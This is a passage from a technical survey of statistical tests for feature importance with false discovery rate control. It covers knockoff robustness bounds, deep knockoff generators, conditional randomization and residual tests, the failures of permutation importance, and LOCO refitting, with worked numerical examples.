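KLⱼ = Σᵢ log [Pⱼ(xᵢⱼ) Qⱼ(x̃ᵢⱼ) / (Qⱼ(xᵢⱼ) Pⱼ(x̃ᵢⱼ))].

The sum runs over the n labelled samples. Here xᵢⱼ and x̃ᵢⱼ are the values of feature j and its knockoff in sample i, and the probabilities are conditional on the other features in that sample. Suppose someone knows Pⱼ and Qⱼ and sees the two columns of a null feature without being told which is the knockoff. The odds in favour of the correct identification are e^KLⱼ to 1. If Qⱼ = Pⱼ, then KLⱼ is zero and the odds are even.

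For knockoff+ at target q, and for every ε ≥ 0,

FDR ≤ q × e^ε + P(KLⱼ > ε for at least one null feature).

This holds at every sample size, for any relationship between Y and the features and any score with the sign-flip property. The Qⱼ must not depend on the labelled data. They may come from separate regressions, one per feature, even if no joint distribution is compatible with all of them.

The proof for exact knockoffs showed that the expected value of V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most 1. With estimated distributions, a null Wⱼ with KLⱼ ≤ ε is at most e^ε times as likely to be positive as negative, given its size and all the other W's. The new proof splits V⁺/(1 + V⁻) into one term per null feature. For each feature it uses the threshold that would result if Wⱼ were positive, which doesn't depend on the actual sign of Wⱼ. The expected value of each term is then at most e^ε times what it would be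 with "Wⱼ is positive" replaced by "Wⱼ is negative". After the replacement, if k terms are non-zero, each is at most 1/k, so they add up to at most 1.

For a numerical case, take 1,000 independent binary features and a target of 10%. The researcher assumes that each feature equals 1 with probability 0.5, but the true probability is 0.501. No sample can then add more than δ = log(0.501/0.499) = 0.004 to KLⱼ. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − 1/p, every KLⱼ is at most

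nδ²/2 + 2δ√(n log p).

With n = 1,000 this is 0.008 + 0.665 = 0.673. Since e^0.673 is 1.96, the FDR is at most 19.6% + 0.1%, or 19.7%.

| True probability | Labelled samples | Limit on every KLⱼ | Bound on the FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 250 | 0.33 | 14.1% |
| 0.501 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 19.7% |
| 0.501 | 4,000 | 1.36 | 39.1% |
| 0.5001 | 4,000 | 0.13 | 11.5% |
| 0.51 | 1,000 | 7.45 | none below 100% |

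More labelled data makes the bound worse because KLⱼ is a sum over the labelled samples, and each one can add evidence that the knockoff doesn't match. Unlabelled data helps because the error in Qⱼ typically shrinks like 1/√N when it is estimated from N samples. The bound depends roughly on the ratio of n, the number of labelled samples, to N. For normally distributed features, each directly related to at most s others, Barber and colleagues find that N must be much larger than n × s × log²p. With n = p = 1,000 and s = 10, that means much more than 480,000 unlabelled samples, ignoring constants.

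The bound also covers scores that nobody would use. For example, suppose that in the last row of the table every feature is null and Wⱼ is the mean of Xⱼ minus the mean of its knockoff. This score has the sign-flip property although it ignores Y. At a target of 20%, knockoff+ would typically select well over 100 features, all of them false. The error would hardly affect a score based on correlation with Y, computed on centred columns. The paper also proves a partial converse. If KLⱼ is almost always at least ε, some selection procedure that would be valid under Qⱼ has an FDR of about q(2 − e^−ε) or more. This lower bound matches the upper bound when ε is small, but it never exceeds 2q, so it leaves open whether the much larger inflations in the table can occur in general.

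### Scores that cannot see the difference

Fan, Gao and Lv (2023), in *ARK*, define closeness differently. Exact knockoffs must exist whose values are close, sample by sample, to the approximate ones, but the researcher doesn't have to construct the exact ones. If they exist and the scores are regular enough, the FDR is at or below the target in the limit of large samples, even if the researcher estimates the distribution from the samples used for selection. The relevant features must also be a vanishing share of all features, and the detailed results cover only particular scores. The conditions are stricter for marginal correlations than for regression coefficients.

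They compare the two theories on independent features that follow a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, when the researcher uses normal knockoffs. For the KL-based bound to approach the target, ν² must be much larger than n × min(n, p). The new theory requires ν² to be much larger than s⁴(log p)^(4+4/γ), where s measures how many features matter and γ is between 0 and 1. This condition doesn't depend on the sample size n, but it is less demanding than the first only when n is very large. For n = p = 1,000, again ignoring constants, the first condition requires ν far above 1,000, and the second requires ν far above 2,200 even with s = 1.

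Neither theory explains why normal knockoffs seem to work for binary features. If every feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, normal knockoffs are easy to tell from the features because they take other values. Exact knockoffs are also +1 or −1, so they are never close to normal draws. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) therefore places its conditions on the W's alone.

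1. Over the relevant range of t, the expected numbers of null features with W ≥ t and with W ≤ −t have a ratio that tends to 1.
2. The actual counts stay close to the expected ones.
3. The selection threshold falls in that range with probability tending to 1.

A correlation or a regression coefficient adds up contributions from many samples, so it is approximately normal whatever the distribution of the features. If the knockoffs match the features' means and covariances, a null feature and its knockoff get nearly interchangeable scores. The paper proves asymptotic FDR control for marginal correlations, least-squares coefficients, and a corrected version of the lasso that works when p exceeds n.

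The number of strong signals must grow without limit, and the two regression results assume a linear model. The lasso result also needs b × s × log⁷(np)/√n to tend to zero, where s is the number of relevant features and b is the largest number of non-zero entries in any column of the inverse covariance matrix of the features and knockoffs. For n = p = 1,000 and b = s = 1, this quantity is about three million. The theorem explains how the method can work, but it doesn't show that 1,000 samples are enough.

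The simulations are more reassuring. With 300 or 600 correlated binary features, 150 to 600 samples and a target FDR of 20%, the average FDR over 100 runs ranged from 12.0% to 21.6% across linear and nonlinear responses. On HIV data with binary mutations, the FDR was near or below 20% for most drugs when mutations on a panel linked to treatment were counted as true discoveries. Distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear dependence, was the most powerful score on the HIV data, but the theorems do not cover it.

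Fan and colleagues conjecture that knockoffs must match higher moments if the scores use higher moments. A neural network produces such scores, so the proofs do not cover DeepPINK with normal knockoffs.

Even a plain correlation can fail if the features depend on one another in ways that their covariances don't capture. Suppose that in each sample every feature is an independent standard normal draw times a common factor, whose square is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. The features are uncorrelated with variance 1, so normal knockoffs are fresh independent draws. If Y is a sum of some of the features, Y tends to be large in magnitude in the same samples as the null features. The sum of products of a null feature with Y then has a standard deviation 28% larger than the same sum for its knockoff, so the largest null W's are mostly positive. This could happen in a language model if the length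 of the activation vectors varies from word to word.

### Generating knockoffs for other distributions

Generating realistic new samples is not enough to produce valid knockoffs. *Deep Knockoffs* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2018) points out that an independent draw from the true distribution, like a shuffled copy, loses the relationship between each knockoff and the other original features.

The best-understood case comes from genetics. A hidden Markov model treats a chromosome as a chain of hidden states, each depending only on the one before, and each genotype as a random draw that depends only on its own state. To build knockoffs, the researcher samples the hidden states given the genotypes, makes a knockoff of the chain, and draws new genotypes from the knockoff states. This method is exact if the model is exact, and geneticists can estimate the model's parameters from very large collections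 of genotypes.

Where no such model exists, Romano and colleagues train a network that takes X and random noise as inputs and returns X̃. The main term of the training loss is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions A and B:

E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(a, b)] + E[k(b, b′)].

Here a and a′ are independent draws from A, b and b′ are independent draws from B, and k measures similarity, for example exp(−‖a − b‖²/2ξ²) with a chosen width ξ. With this k, the distance is zero only if A and B are the same. Training makes the joint distribution of (X, X̃) resemble its distribution after features are swapped with their knockoffs. Copying X would make the two distributions match exactly but leave no power, so the loss also controls the correlation between each feature and its knockoff. Another term matches means and covariances.

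*Robust inference with knockoffs* cites experiments from *Deep Knockoffs* in which matching two moments failed to control the FDR for heavy-tailed features. It describes the trained generator as extremely effective at controlling the FDR, but this finding is empirical, since no theorem establishes how small the training loss must be.

KnockoffGAN trains one network to generate knockoffs and another to identify which features have been swapped with their knockoffs. Romano and colleagues note that it trains four interacting networks at once, and they expect their own loss to be easier to minimize. Chen and colleagues used KnockoffGAN for DeepROCK, but their simulations hardly test the generator, because the inputs are independent and fresh draws from the same distribution would already be valid knockoffs.

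Deep Direct Likelihood Knockoffs (DDLK) first fits a density to the features by maximum likelihood. It then trains a generator to minimize the KL divergence between (X, X̃) and its swapped version, concentrating on the swaps with the largest divergence. This divergence is close to the quantity in the robustness bound, since the expected value of KLⱼ is the divergence from swapping feature j with its knockoff. But the generator's training relies on the fitted density, so errors in that density carry over to the knockoffs.

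*DiffKnock* (2025) builds knockoffs with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into data by removing the noise in small steps. The paper states the usual FDR guarantee, which requires exact swap symmetry, but a trained generator achieves this symmetry only approximately.

Some work on networks still uses simpler constructions. Liao and colleagues built knockoffs of their filters with the equi-correlated fixed-X formula, but their networks meet neither the fixed-X assumptions nor the model-X assumption, so neither guarantee applies.

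### Covariances from too few samples

Even normal knockoffs are hard to build when the number of features p is close to the number of samples n. With 1,000 features, the covariance matrix has 500,500 distinct entries, and the errors in a sample covariance matrix are systematic. If the features are independent with variance 1, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the sample eigenvalues of a large matrix spread from about (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))². With two samples per feature, the smallest is about 0.09. The equi-correlated choice then sets s to 0.17, so each knockoff has a correlation of about 0.83 with its feature, although an uncorrelated knockoff would be valid. If p exceeds n, some sample eigenvalues are zero, so the sample covariance matrix can't be inverted as the formula requires.

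Shrinkage replaces the sample matrix with a weighted average of itself and a simple matrix, such as the identity. This makes the matrix invertible and allows a larger s, which increases power, but it also weakens real correlations. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, only X₂ is relevant, and shrinkage halves the correlation to 0.45. The formula then allows s = 1, and the knockoff of X₁ has a correlation of only 0.36 with X₂, so the null feature X₁ easily scores higher than its knockoff. With the same wrong matrix but s = 0.2, the knockoff's correlation with X₂ is 0.76. Keeping knockoffs closer to the originals therefore gives some protection against a bad estimate, but reduces power.

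A factor model assumes that a few common factors account for all the dependence among the features. With five factors and 1,000 features, the researcher estimates about 6,000 numbers instead of the 500,500 in an unrestricted covariance matrix. They can then sample the factors given the features and redraw only the part of each feature that the factors don't explain. If the model is right, the resulting knockoffs are exact. They aren't exact if two near-duplicate features are correlated beyond what the common factors explain, because each feature's knockoff loses that extra correlation with the other feature.

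One can also assume that the inverse covariance matrix is sparse, meaning that each feature is directly related to only a few others. The requirement on N above relies on this assumption and on the graphical lasso, which estimates the inverse with a penalty on its non-zero entries. Lu and colleagues also estimated an inverse covariance matrix for DeepPINK, and the FDR in their simulations stayed below the target even with three times as many inputs as samples. But the entries of the true inverse matrix halved with each step away from the diagonal, so most were practically zero, and the simulations are only weak evidence about features with many direct relationships.

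### Checking the knockoffs

The swap condition can be checked directly on held-out samples. The researcher generates knockoffs for the samples, swaps a feature with its knockoff in half of them, and tests whether the two halves have the same distribution, for instance by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the condition holds for each feature alone, it holds for every set of features, so in principle the researcher needs only p comparisons instead of 2ᵖ.

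Passing this test doesn't show that the FDR is under control. In the binary example with a true probability of 0.51, it would take about 45,000 held-out samples for the expected difference between one feature's mean and its knockoff's to reach three standard errors. Yet the bad score selected more than 100 null features with only 1,000 samples, because knockoff+ combines small errors across all the features. A single test on all the features at once may miss one badly matched pair among thousands of good ones. Knockoffs that exactly copy their features pass any swap test, so the correlation between each feature and its knockoff needs checking too. A failed test may also be harmless, as it is for normal knockoffs of binary features when the score is a correlation.

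Researchers can measure the FDR itself with semi-synthetic checks. They keep the real features, simulate a response from a few of them, run the whole procedure many times and count the false discoveries. Xing and colleagues did this with tomato genotypes and found that, with 2,000 inputs, DeepPINK's FDR was 24.4% against a target of 20%.

The result of the check depends on how the response is simulated. Suppose again that X₁ = X₂² + noise, where X₂ is symmetric around zero. X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated, so a normal knockoff of X₁ does not depend on X₂². If the simulated response is linear in X₂, neither X₁ nor its knockoff is correlated with it, and the check shows no problem. If the real label depends on X₂², the null feature X₁ is correlated with the label but its knockoff is not, so a correlation score will increasingly favour X₁ as the sample grows. A better check would fit a network to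 the real labels using only a chosen subset of the features, then simulate responses from that network. The other features are then null by construction, and the response is about as nonlinear as the relationship the network learned.

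## Randomization and residual tests for each feature

Knockoff methods evaluate all the features together and don't produce p-values for individual features. The alternative is to test each feature separately and correct the resulting p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) or another method. Y is again an outside label or measurement, and the null is the conditional null unless stated otherwise. X now denotes the single feature under test, and Z denotes all the other candidates.

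### The conditional randomization test

Candès and colleagues proposed the conditional randomization test (CRT) in the same paper as model-X knockoffs. It requires the distribution of X given Z.

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how much X helps to explain Y, such as the size of its lasso coefficient, and compute it on the data.
2. Redraw the whole column X from its distribution given Z, without looking at Y, and recompute T with the new column in place of the original. Do this B times.
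3. Compute p = (1 + number of redraws with T at least as large as the original) / (B + 1).

Under the null, X is independent of Y given Z, so given Y and Z the original column is another draw from the distribution that produced the redraws. The original T is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, and the probability that p is at most u is itself at most u.

If two of 99 redraws give a statistic at least as large as the original, p is 3/100. The argument holds at every sample size and for any statistic T. A badly chosen T reduces power but doesn't cause extra false positives.

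The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so testing many features takes a lot of computation. To make a single discovery among 32,768 features at q = 0.1, BH requires a p-value of at most 0.1/32,768, or about 3 in a million, which takes about 330,000 redraws. If T comes from a fitted model, each redraw means refitting the model, and testing every feature takes more than ten billion fits. If 100 features pass together, the cut-off is 100 times higher and about 3,300 redraws per feature are enough, but the researcher doesn't know the number of discoveries in advance.

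This burden comes from multiple testing, not from the test itself. *Conditional Randomization Rank Test* (2021) reports that some less computationally intensive versions of the CRT, described below as distilled tests, performed about as well with 100 redraws as with 50,000 in simulations of a single hypothesis test.

### Holding out samples

Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, avoid the refitting by splitting the data. They train a model on one part and use its loss on the other as the statistic, where a low loss counts as evidence for the feature. Each redraw replaces X only in the held-out samples, so the model only has to make new predictions. This is a CRT with a particular choice of T, so its p-values are valid for the same reason.

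Because the loss is an average over samples, the researcher can reduce computation further by computing each held-out sample's loss at a grid of possible values of X and storing the results. For each redraw, the researcher then only selects and averages stored losses. With 50 grid points, the model makes 50 predictions per sample for each feature, regardless of the number of redraws.

The holdout test usually leaves most of the data out of the statistic. Tansey and colleagues also offer a cross-validated version, which trains one model per fold and sums the losses over all samples. This version has more power but no proof of validity, because the models are trained on original values of X from the other folds and never on redrawn values, so the original column is no longer exchangeable with the redrawn ones. In their simulations, the p-values were still valid or conservative.

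Their benchmark has 500 samples and 500 features, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features. Forty features affect the response, half of them through a nonlinear function, and the target FDR is 10%. They used a neural network to estimate the distribution of each feature given the others, but a single estimate was not accurate enough to keep the FDR at the target. They then fitted 100 estimates to resampled data and used the spread among them to set a range of weights for the redraws. To be pessimistic, they took weights from the upper part of the range for redraws that counted against the feature and from the lower part for the others. This brought the FDR close to 10% with little loss of power.

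With the lasso as the predictive model, the cross-validated test found 45% of the relevant features on average, compared with 15% for lasso knockoffs. The test did poorly with random forests because a small change in one feature often leaves a forest's prediction unchanged. This produces ties, which count against the feature.

### Leaving out the feature

Liu, Katsevich and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation*, keep all the samples and instead leave X out of the expensive regression. The simplest version of their distilled test first regresses Y on Z, which gives a prediction d_Y for each sample. It then takes the mean of X given Z, written d_X, from the known distribution. The statistic is

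T = |Σᵢ (yᵢ − d_Y,ᵢ)(xᵢ − d_X,ᵢ)|.

Y and Z don't change between redraws, so the large regression runs once and each redraw only requires computing a new sum. If X given Z is normal with variance σ², no redraws are needed, because the sum inside T is normal under the null given Y and Z, with mean zero and variance σ² Σᵢ (yᵢ − d_Y,ᵢ)². The p-value is exact even if the regression predicts Y badly. A sum 4.67 standard deviations from zero gives a p-value of 3 in a million, which would otherwise take 330,000 redraws to establish.

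Liu and colleagues tested which of 164 genes are related to the stage of breast cancer in 1,396 cases, at a target FDR of 10%. They ran each method 300 times.

| Method | Minutes per run | Genes selected |
|---|---|---|
| Original CRT | 443.3 | 3 in most runs |
| Holdout test | 3.1 | 3 in most runs |
| Distilled test | 0.8 | 5 in most runs |
| Knockoffs | 0.3 | none in about 45% of runs, at least 10 in the rest |

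Knockoffs did badly because they can't return a list of fewer than ten features at this target. Liu and colleagues found independent research linking cancer to all five genes the distilled test selected. This is weak confirmation, since the 164 candidates came from a study of breast cancer mutations. The simulations are better evidence on power, where the distilled test beat the holdout test by up to about 50 percentage points.

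Screening saves more time. A quick lasso on the labelled data picks promising features, and every other feature gets a p-value of 1 without a test. Raising a p-value can't make it invalid, so this is safe as long as BH still counts all the features. Dropping the screened-out features from the count can invalidate the false discovery control. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 null features, keeps the ten with the smallest p-values and runs BH on those ten alone at q = 0.1. All ten p-values will be around 0.01 or less, and BH will typically select all ten features.

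### Why shuffling a column fails

Permutation importance shuffles the column X across samples and measures how much a trained model's loss rises. A CRT redraws X conditional on Z, but a shuffled column is independent of both Y and Z, so the permutation test is valid for a different null, X ⊥ (Y, Z). A feature that is correlated with the other features violates this null even if it adds no information about Y beyond them. When Tansey and colleagues used shuffles instead of conditional redraws in their benchmark, the FDR rose to nearly 80%.

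A small example shows how the false positives arise. Let Y = X₂ + noise, and let X₁ be a null feature whose correlation with X₂ is 0.9. Both features have mean zero and variance 1. A model trained on limited data might be f(x) = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂. Its expected squared error on new data is only 0.018 above the minimum, because the two features are strongly correlated. Shuffling X₁ raises the error by 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.162, nine times as much. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) derives the general formula for linear models. The rise depends on the errors in the fitted coefficients, so more test data doesn't remove it and makes the false discovery more likely.

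Flexible models add a second problem. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if the features include sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one creates examples of pregnant men, for whom no training data constrain the model's predictions. They simulated a linear response with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9, and trained models on 2,000 samples. Permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three independent features with the same coefficient, and frequently above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. Fitted linear models gave the correct order because their predictions away from the data are linear, like the true response.

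*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) was still arguing against the practice seven years later. Its alternatives include conditional versions of the importance measure and knockoffs built after transforming the features to be normally distributed.

### Shuffling only the unpredictable part

To fix permutation importance, Chamma and colleagues predict X from Z with a random forest, shuffle only the residuals, and add them back to the predictions. In the example above, the new X₁ is 0.9X₂ plus a shuffled residual. It has the same joint distribution with X₂ and Y as the original, so the expected rise in error is zero. To get a p-value, they divide the average rise in loss by its estimated standard deviation and compare the result with a normal distribution.

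They prove that these p-values are valid in the limit of large training and test sets, provided the model converges to the best predictor. In simulations with 300 samples and 100 features, plain and conditional permutation ranked the features almost equally well at every correlation up to 0.8, but only conditional permutation kept the false positive rate at 5%.

Plain permutation flagged 66 brain measurements as important for predicting age in data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The conditional version dropped 16 of them. The theory predicts a decrease, but nobody knows which of the 16 are null.

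Shuffled residuals match the distribution of X given Z only if the distribution of the residuals doesn't depend on Z. If X is zero on most samples, a low prediction plus a shuffled residual can give a negative value that X never takes. A second version of the method samples within the leaves of a random forest instead, which should avoid such values.

### A test built on TabPFN

All the randomization tests depend on a good model of X given Z, and fitting one for every feature takes work. Salem uses TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on a vast number of synthetic tables. It takes a new table as context and returns a predictive distribution for any column without further training. One TabPFN model predicts Y from all the features, and another predicts X from Z. The test statistic is the average log probability that the first model assigns to the true labels on a held-out 20% of the data. The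 second model supplies 1,000 redraws of each feature, with each value chosen at random from 200 predicted quantiles.

The table below gives results from five runs on each of 11 simulated data sets, with each feature tested at the 5% level. The counts of false rejections are calculated from the published rates.

| Response Y | Features (relevant) | Power | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3X₁ − 2X₂ + X₃ + noise | 10 (3) | 100% | 1 of 35 |
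| X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + noise | 5 (5) | 100% | no null features |
| 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ + noise | 5 (2) | 100% | 1 of 15 |
| X₁ + X₂ + noise | 20 (2) | 100% | 3 of 90 |
| X₁ + noise, X₂ nearly a copy of X₁ | 5 (1) | 100% | 2 of 20 |
| 10 sin(πX₁X₂) + 20(X₃ − 0.5)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅ + noise | 10 (5) | 100% | 1 of 25 |
| X₁² + X₂X₃ − X₄ + sin(X₅) + noise | 10 (5) | 60% | 0 of 25 |
| arctan((X₁ + X₂)/(X₃ + 0.1)) + X₄² + noise | 10 (4) | 40% | 0 of 30 |
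| XOR of the signs of X₁ and X₂ | 5 (2) | 100% | 0 of 15 |
| 1 if X₁ > 0.5, otherwise 0, + noise | 5 (1) | 100% | 0 of 20 |
| sin(X₁) + noise, X₂ nearly a copy of X₁ | 2 (1) | 0% | 0 of 5 |

Across all the data sets, the test falsely rejected 8 of 280 true nulls, or 2.9%. That is encouraging, but the counts are too small to show how the test behaves on any one kind of data. Salem also gives no sample sizes, describes a twelfth data set without reporting its results, and says in one passage that error rates were inflated on two data sets, though the table lists those rates as 3% and zero.

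The paper's claim that the p-values are valid in finite samples would hold if TabPFN returned the exact distribution of X given Z, but it returns an estimate, as Salem acknowledges when discussing the test's limitations. Salem also doesn't correct for multiple testing in the experiments. With 1,000 redraws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so BH at q = 0.1 could not make a lone discovery among more than 100 features.

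### Multiplying residuals

The generalized covariance measure of Shah and Peters replaces the distribution of X given Z with its mean, which is much easier to estimate. The researcher regresses Y on Z and X on Z, by any method, and multiplies the two residuals for each sample to get Rᵢ. The statistic is

T = √n × (mean of the Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of the Rᵢ),

and under the null it is approximately standard normal. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* uses this measure to test clusters of network units because it needs only regressions.

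The test tolerates fairly large errors in the two regressions because the errors are multiplied together. Each estimated residual is the true residual plus an estimation error, εₓ + eₓ for X and εᵧ + eᵧ for Y, so their product has four terms. Under the null, εₓεᵧ averages to zero, and the two terms that mix a true residual with an estimation error also average out under mild conditions. The remaining term, eₓeᵧ, has an average no larger than the square root of the product of the two mean squared errors. This bias must be small compared with 1/√n, the scale of random variation in the mean. With 10,000 samples and mean squared errors of 0.01 in both regressions, the bias can be as large as 1/√n, or 0.01, so at least one regression must be more accurate. If the mean of X given Z is known exactly, eₓ is zero and the regression for Y can be poor. The distilled test uses the same product, which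 may help explain why Liu and colleagues found it robust when they replaced a skewed distribution of X with a normal one.

The measure detects a dependence only if the covariance of X and Y given Z is non-zero on average. In the XOR example, if the second coin is 0, Y equals the first coin and their covariance is 1/4. If the second coin is 1, Y is the opposite of the first coin and the covariance is −1/4. The average is zero, so the test can't detect the first coin at any sample size. The simplest distilled test has the same limitation. Liu and colleagues extend that test by letting X interact with the few features in Z that best predict Y, but neither coin predicts Y by itself, so a lasso would select the right partner only by chance.

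Testing the residuals for any kind of dependence, instead of just correlation, could lead to false rejections. Shah and Peters give the example X = Z × N₁ and Y = Z × N₂, where Z, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are independent given Z, and their means given Z are zero, so the residuals are X and Y themselves. Both tend to be far from zero when Z is, so a sensitive test of independence would reject the null hypothesis even though it is true.

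*The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (2022) first learns what to correlate with Y. On one half of the data, the researcher estimates how much X changes the prediction,

h(X, Z) = E[Y | X, Z] − E[Y | Z].

On the other half, they apply the residual product test with h(X, Z) in place of X. If the estimate of h is perfect, the expected product is E[h(X, Z)²], which is positive whenever X changes the mean of Y. For the XOR coins, h is 1/2 when Y is 1 and −1/2 when Y is 0, so the product is 1/4 on every sample.

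In exchange, only half the data is left for the test itself, and its power depends on how well h can be estimated from the first half. The test's null is the loss null for squared error, so with a continuous response it can miss a feature that changes only the spread of the response. For a binary label, this null is the same as the conditional null.

### What these tests assume compared with knockoffs

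| Method | What the researcher must know or estimate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoffs | joint distribution of all the features | FDR, at every sample size |
| CRT, holdout and distilled tests | distribution of each tested feature given the others | p-values, at every sample size |
| Conditional permutation | mean of each feature given the others, with residuals unrelated to them, and a good predictor of Y | p-values, in large samples |
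| Generalized covariance measure | means of the feature and of Y given the other features | p-values, in large samples |
| Projected covariance measure | means of Y and of a learned function given the other features | p-values, in large samples |

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, by the hardness theorem. The CRT needs much weaker assumptions than knockoffs to test a single feature, but about equally strong ones to test all the features, since the full set of conditional distributions usually determines the joint distribution. The CRT is still easier to carry out, because each redraw involves one column, while knockoffs must remain symmetric under every possible swap. If the other features determine a feature exactly, every redraw equals the original and the p-value is 1, so neither the CRT nor knockoffs can select it.

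Errors in the estimated distribution matter more as the cut-off gets smaller. A CRT at level α has a false positive rate of at most α + D, where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and assumed distributions give to any set of possible columns. For the earlier binary feature, with a true probability of 0.501 and an assumed one of 0.5, D is about 0.025 with 1,000 samples. A test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of at most 7.5%, which many researchers would accept. At a cut-off of 3 in a million, the bound is still about 2.5%, thousands of times the nominal level. The actual rate may be far below this bound with a sensible statistic, but it is no longer guaranteed to be close to the nominal level. The normal approximations behind the residual tests are also least reliable this far into the tails.

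### Benjamini-Hochberg with dependent p-values

Even exact p-values don't guarantee FDR control, because the tests use the same labels and overlapping features, which can make the p-values dependent. BH provably controls the FDR when p-values are independent or have the form of positive dependence called PRDS, but conditional tests can easily produce negative dependence. Suppose two null features have a correlation of 0.9 and are independent of the other features. If we regress each on the other, the residuals have a correlation of −0.9, so the two features' residual products tend to have opposite signs. One-sided tests on these statistics violate PRDS. Two-sided tests ignore the sign, which removes the problem for this pair but not for every set of features.

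Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their p-values don't satisfy the condition and have an unknown dependence structure. They use BH anyway because it is very robust outside adversarial constructions, and the FDR in their simulations supports this. The choice is reasonable, but the evidence for FDR control is empirical, whereas exact knockoffs provably control the FDR.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction would restore the proof, but a single discovery among 32,768 features would take about 3.6 million redraws. The Bonferroni correction at level 0.1 would need only the original 330,000.

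## Tests based on the loss of predictive performance

Y is again an outside label or measurement, and a feature is useful for predicting it if withholding the feature makes the predictions worse. Researchers can retrain the model without the feature, which shows whether the other features can replace it. They can also keep the trained model and mask the feature with a reference value, which shows how much that model's accuracy relies on the feature.

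### Refitting without the feature

The importance of feature j is ψⱼ = R(X₋ⱼ) − R(X), where R is the lowest achievable expected loss, so ψⱼ is zero exactly when the loss null is true. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) estimates it by training one model f on all the features and another, f₋ⱼ, on all except Xⱼ. For each held-out sample, it computes

Dᵢ = L(yᵢ, f₋ⱼ(xᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

The average of the Dᵢ is an estimate of ψⱼ, and a one-sided test rejects the null if this average is large compared with its standard error. Testing p features takes p + 1 training runs. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that, for squared error, ψⱼ is half the rise in loss from redrawing Xⱼ given the other features, so LOCO and conditional permutation estimate the same quantity up to a factor of two.

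Williamson and colleagues explain when fitted models can replace the best possible ones in estimating importance. Near the best predictor the expected loss is almost flat, so a model with a typical error of size d has an excess loss of order d². If d shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the excess loss shrinks faster than 1/√n, the scale of random variation in an average of n losses. The importance estimate is then approximately normal around the true importance, provided its variance doesn't vanish. With 10,000 samples, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, so the requirement is fairly mild.

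### When the true importance is zero

The variance in the normal approximation vanishes when the feature is null. Under squared error or cross-entropy, the best predictor is then the same function with or without the feature, so using the best predictors would make every Dᵢ exactly zero. Statisticians call this a degenerate null. In practice the Dᵢ are not zero, but they reflect only the errors of the two fitted models, which need not average out to zero.

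Suppose the noise in Y has variance 1, and the full and reduced networks have mean squared errors of 0.010 and 0.012 relative to the best predictor, with unrelated errors. The Dᵢ then have a mean of 0.002 even though the feature does not help prediction, and their average has a standard error of about 0.3/√n. The mean of 0.002 is 0.7 standard errors with 10,000 test samples, but 4.8 with 500,000, where the test almost always rejects. If the reduced network had happened to fit better, the test would almost never reject.

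In *AICO*, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026) ran LOCO ten times on a simulated classification task with seven null features and 500,000 test samples. Across those runs, LOCO rejected 33 of the 70 true nulls at both the 5% and the 1% level. That is about what we would expect if each verdict depended on which of two training runs went better. They give a similar explanation, that small differences between separately trained networks don't fully cancel.

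There are three common remedies.

- Sample splitting scores the full model on one half of the test data and the reduced model on the other half. The two average losses are then independent, and the variance of their difference doesn't vanish.
- Added noise gives each Dᵢ an independent random error, which keeps the variance above a fixed level.
- A margin changes the null to ψⱼ ≤ δ for some chosen δ > 0, so that a tiny difference no longer counts.

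The table compares them at the 5% level, again with a noise variance of 1 in Y. The second column gives the number of test samples needed for an 80% chance of detecting a feature with an importance of 0.01, assuming perfectly fitted models. The third gives the false positive rate for the null feature above with 500,000 test samples.

| Test | Samples needed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2,500 | 99.9% |
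| Sample splitting | 500,000 | 13% |
| Added noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 3,100 | 99.8% |
| Added noise, standard deviation 1 | 64,000 | 39% |
| Margin of 0.005 | 9,900 | almost 0% |

Sample splitting needs 200 times as much data because it no longer compares the two models on the same samples. Its false positive rate approaches 5% in large studies if the models improve at the rate above. Adding a little noise barely reduces power but hardly helps, and adding a lot makes the result depend on the random draw. The margin of 0.005 works best here, but only because it exceeds the difference of 0.002 between the two networks. It also prevents the test from detecting any feature with an importance below 0.005, however large the sample.

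### Approximating the refit

Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, avoid most of the cost of LOCO by training only the full network. To approximate the model without feature j, they replace the feature with its mean and let the weights θ change by a small amount Δ. If the change is small enough, the network's output is nearly linear in it:

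h(x; θ + Δ) ≈ h(x; θ) + ∇h(x; θ) · Δ,

where ∇h is the gradient with respect to the weights. Finding Δ is then a logistic regression with a penalty on large weight changes, which is a convex problem and much easier than training a network. The name "lazy training" refers to the fact that the weights barely move.

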